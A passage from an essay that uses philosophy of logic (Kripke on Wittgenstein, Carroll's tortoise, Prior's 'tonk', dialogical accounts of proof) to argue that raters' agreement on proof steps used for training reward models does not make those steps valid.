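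In section 202 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein distinguishes following a rule from thinking that one is following it. In section 258, he imagines someone using a private sign with no independent check. In that case "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so it makes no sense to talk about "right" at all. In Kripke's reading, the distinction requires other people, who can tell someone that he has made a mistake.

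None of this shows that agreement makes 125 the sum of 68 and 57. Even Kripke's sceptic accepts that 125 is their sum, and questions only whether the person used "+" for sums. A community can decide what a symbol stands for, as users of a spreadsheet program decide how to read −3², but the result under a given reading doesn't depend on their agreement. If "sum" is as open to interpretation as "+", so is "agree". If no word has a definite application to a new case until people agree on it, the claim that raters agree about a new step has no definite meaning either.

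Many critics also doubt that a community can set a standard of correctness if an individual can't. Blackburn (1984) equates the correct and incorrect application of a term with truth and falsity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a community's dispositions are finite too, so they also fit a function that differs from addition for very large numbers. And if "whatever seems right is right" makes correctness meaningless for one person, it does the same for a thousand people who think alike. Wright (1984) presents Wittgenstein as arguing that a community can support a thin notion of correct usage, but can't make meaning objective any more than an isolated speaker can.

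Suppose everyone forgets to carry a digit when adding numbers with more than 100 digits. If correctness depended on what the community is disposed to say, their answers would be right. Blackburn's argument suggests that the answers could still be wrong by the same rule everyone follows for shorter numbers. On Kripke's account, nobody could point this out, but that doesn't show there is no mistake.

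Paul Boghossian raised a further objection in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989). If Smith knows that he is drunk and bad at arithmetic, it would be absurd for him to accept that Jones understands addition only if Jones agrees with his answers. Smith should require agreement only when his own answers are reliable. But then the test is whether Jones gives the correct sums, and Smith's answers are no longer part of it. Likewise, OpenAI's screening of raters by their agreement with its researchers made sense only because the researchers' labels were mostly right.

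For McDowell (1984), the idea at stake is that things are a certain way whether or not anyone investigates them. He thinks the paradox comes from assuming that people must interpret a rule before they can follow it. In his view, training in a shared custom lets them follow it directly. Others, including Colin McGinn, hold that a person alone on an island could follow rules too. Avner Baz reports that almost everyone now thinks Kripke was wrong in some way about both meaning and Wittgenstein. That consensus doesn't settle the matter, but Kripke's argument supports only a limited conclusion, that people could have no rules without a good deal of agreement in practice. It doesn't show that each new step is valid only if people accept it.

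### The tortoise's notebook

Agreement might still be needed to get from a rule to a conclusion. The logician Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagines a tortoise who considers this argument:

- **A:** Things that equal the same thing equal each other.
- **B:** These two sides of a triangle equal the same thing.
- **Z:** These two sides equal each other.

The fifth line of the fraction problem uses the same principle, since 5x and 6x − 14 both equal 2(3x − 7).

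The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, pointing out that he would also have to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Each time the tortoise grants a new premise, the argument needs another one to connect the longer list to Z. Months later, Achilles has written down more than 1,000 premises and the tortoise has still not accepted Z.

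Achilles' mistake is to treat a rule of inference as one more premise. People who infer Z from A and B draw the conclusion without first adding a statement that they may do so. According to Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, the philosopher Peter Winch took the lesson to be that learning to infer is learning to do something. A rater can reasonably ask a proof to state the theorem behind each step, but not to give a written justification for every use of a theorem, because then no proof would ever end.

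Someone who thinks validity is agreement could say that people draw the conclusion because of their shared training, since the premises alone can't make them draw it. This may well be true, but adding agreement to the argument doesn't help Achilles. If he writes down that all competent people accept the step from A and B to Z, the tortoise can grant this too and still ask why he should accept Z. The regress arises because no list of statements can make anyone infer anything, and a statement about what people accept only adds to the list. The tortoise's refusal doesn't make the argument invalid either. If A and B are true, the two sides of the triangle are equal whether or not he accepts that they are.

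### A word that proves anything

If learning logic means learning to use certain rules, perhaps the rules are correct because people have adopted them. For example, one might say that "and" means whatever its rules make it mean: from "P and Q" one may infer P, and from P together with Q one may infer "P and Q". The logician Arthur Prior attacked this idea in *The Runabout Inference-Ticket* (1960) by inventing a new word, "tonk", with two rules:

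- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

Murphy (2016) quotes part of Prior's own example, which goes like this:

1. 2 and 2 are 4.
2. 2 and 2 are 4 tonk 2 and 2 are 5. (From line 1, by the first rule)
3. 2 and 2 are 5. (From line 2, by the second rule)

Since B can be any sentence, tonk lets people derive any conclusion from any premise. If a developer told raters to accept both rules, the raters could agree on every step of this proof, and a false conclusion would get three positive labels. Agreement to use a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the rule will lead from true premises only to true conclusions.

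No assignment of truth and falsity could make both rules preserve truth. If A is true and B is false, the first rule preserves truth only if "A tonk B" is true, and the second only if it is false.

Nuel Belnap replied in *Tonk, Plonk and Plink* (1962) that people can still define logical words by their rules, provided that the rules fit what they already accept about which inferences work. A new word should not allow them to derive anything expressed in the old vocabulary that they couldn't derive before. Tonk fails because "2 and 2 are 5" doesn't contain the word, yet now follows from "2 and 2 are 4". Belnap compared this to defining an operation "?" on fractions by

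a/b ? c/d = (a + c)/(b + d)

The formula a/b ? c/d = (a+c)/(b+d) gives 1/2 ? 1/1 = 2/3. But 1/2 is the same number as 2/4, and 2/4 ? 1/1 = 3/5, so 2/3 would have to equal 3/5. No such operation on fractions can exist, even if everyone agrees to the formula.

Belnap's test compares new rules with existing ones, so it can't show that the existing ones are right. Christian Romero Rodríguez explains that tonk yields every conclusion if consequence is transitive, meaning that people can chain inferences together, but that Belnap saw tonk could be compatible with other kinds of consequence. *The Meaning of Tonk* examines a system without this kind of chaining, in which tonk doesn't yield every conclusion. Giving up chaining to keep tonk would be a serious loss, because every proof of more than one step depends on chaining.

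Surely no real community would keep using tonk, because it takes people from true statements to false ones. A defender of agreement could appeal to this, but the community would be rejecting the rule for being invalid, so its rejection can't be what makes the rule invalid.

### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

Mathematicians rarely write out every inference, and they accept theorems through a long process of discussion, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) describe in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. A mathematician first explains an idea to colleagues. If they find it plausible, the mathematician circulates a draft, referees read it, and a journal publishes it. Readers then restate the proof in their own terms, generalise the theorem, find other proofs and use the result in other fields. A theorem that survives all this without leading to contradictions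 gradually becomes established.

The process can take years to find a mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. It was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues stress that other mathematicians, rather than formal logic, correct such errors. They argued from this that computer scientists would never gain much confidence from formal proofs that programs work, because nobody would want to read or discuss them. That argument now looks wrong, at least for mathematics, since the maintainers of Lean's library have vouched for a formal proof of 17 million lines.

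De Millo and colleagues explain how people come to believe theorems. It doesn't follow that belief makes theorems true, and some of their own examples suggest otherwise. An American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same object in topology, and neither could find an error in the other's proof. De Millo and colleagues say that one of the proofs was obviously wrong, although nobody had yet agreed which. They also write that when mathematicians accept a theorem, they take it to be true in the sense that someone could in principle derive it by formal logic, even if nobody ever will.

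The philosopher Jody Azzouni argued in 2004 that ordinary proofs indicate underlying derivations, which would explain why mathematicians agree so much more than people in most other fields. But a derivation that nobody has written down can't directly persuade anyone. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that formally proving one conjecture in number theory would take 2,000 pages, even with set theory and basic analysis taken for granted. However, mathematicians checking a proof can ask for more detail wherever they doubt a step, and each answer brings that part of the proof closer to a derivation. If the step is invalid, the author won't be able to fill the gap. Social checking is therefore reliable to the extent that people ask for such detail and reject the step when nobody can provide it.

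### The prover and the sceptic

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes makes this kind of exchange central to logic in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020). She treats a proof as a dialogue between two imaginary people, Prover and Sceptic. Prover tries to establish the conclusion, and Sceptic asks why a step follows or looks for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The Diversity Reading List's entry on the book describes the exchange as partly adversarial and partly cooperative, since Sceptic wants to block bad proofs but also helps Prover improve good ones.

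Suppose Prover goes from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x + 14. Sceptic can answer with x = 14, which satisfies the first equation but not the second. A tired or polite Sceptic might let the step pass. But validity in this account requires Prover to have a winning strategy, a way to meet every possible objection, and the counterexample means Prover has none, even if nobody mentions it. Similarly, people chose the rules of chess, but a position can contain a forced win that no player has noticed.

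*A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015) distinguishes these specialised dialogues from the looser kind mathematicians hold when they scrutinise each other's proofs. A rater is a real person playing Sceptic, and a positive label records that they had no objection left when time ran out. Dutilh Novaes describes proof as a thoroughly human practice, but her account gives no reason to equate validity with that label.

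### Whether raters form such a community

Even if validity depended on what mathematicians eventually accept, it wouldn't follow that it depends on what raters accept. A rater with 30 seconds to judge a step gives something like a colleague's first reaction at a blackboard. Mathematicians treat that reaction as a reason to write up the proof, not as final acceptance of it.

A rater usually can't question the author, and most steps in training data get a single label. Nobody builds on the steps afterwards, so no later work exposes a false result by contradicting it. When mathematicians accept a bad proof, by contrast, someone may later try to use the theorem and find that it fails, or a rival may have a strong motive to attack the proof.

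Some projects, such as Hard2Verify with its repeated reviews, come closer to the way a mathematical community judges proofs. Giving raters more time and more chances to object should make them more reliable. It still wouldn't reproduce the later stages of acceptance, when mathematicians find new proofs of a theorem and rely on it in unrelated work.

### When logicians disagree

Sometimes competent people disagree about a proof even after unlimited discussion, because they accept different logics. A famous example proves that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. (A rational number is a fraction of whole numbers, such as 3/4, and √2 is irrational.) Let c be √2 raised to the power √2. The proof considers two cases:

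- If c is rational, then √2 to the power √2 is an example.
- If c is irrational, then c to the power √2 is an example, because it equals √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2.

Classical logicians accept that c must be either rational or irrational, so one of the examples works. Constructivists hold that a proof that something exists must provide a way to find it, and they object that this argument doesn't determine which example works. They accept only the weaker conclusion that it is impossible for there to be no example.

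The disagreement is about this proof, not the theorem, since constructivists accept other proofs of it. One uses the fact that √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 is 3. The exponent is irrational because if it were a fraction p/q, 2^p would equal 9^q, and an even number would equal an odd one.

The table shows how careful raters from each school would judge the main claims in the proof by cases, along with a faulty line that someone might write instead.

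| Claim | Classical rater | Constructivist rater |
|---|---|---|
| c is either rational or irrational | Accepts | Rejects, without a way to tell which |
| If c is rational, √2 to the power √2 is an example | Accepts | Accepts |
| If c is irrational, c to the power √2 is an example | Accepts | Accepts |
| So there is an example | Accepts | Rejects as an existence proof |
| Faulty line: c to the power √2 is √2^(√2 + √2) | Rejects | Rejects |

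The faulty line adds the exponents instead of multiplying them, which gives about 2.67 instead of 2. A rater who had missed this error would correct the label once they saw it. But the classical rater already knows that the proof doesn't identify the example and still accepts the proof, like the mathematicians who stood by the argument about the integral of 1/x.

The prover-sceptic account is one way to understand such disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* notes that logicians first developed games of this kind for intuitionistic logic, the usual logic of constructivists, and later extended them to other logics. In the proof above, Sceptic can ask whether c is rational. Constructive rules require Prover to give an answer and stick to it, while classical rules let Prover switch to the other answer if Sceptic refutes the first. French's *Prover-Skeptic Games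 and Logical Pluralism* uses these dialogues to defend the view that more than one logic can be correct.

Under logical pluralism, people have some choice about the rules of inference, and they may reasonably prefer constructive ones if they need a proof to produce an actual number, but they can't choose whether a given step follows under those rules. Philosophers disagree about whether one logic is correct independently of anyone's purposes, and nobody can defend the most basic rules of inference without using some rules of inference. Raters have no special authority to settle that disagreement or to justify the basic rules.

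A developer can keep these disputes out of the labels by stating in the instructions which logic applies. If classical reasoning is allowed, a constructivist rater can mark the proof by cases correct while still thinking that mathematicians should ask for more. Without that instruction, the same rater may mark the first claim negative, and a reward model would learn from that label as if the proof contained a mistake.
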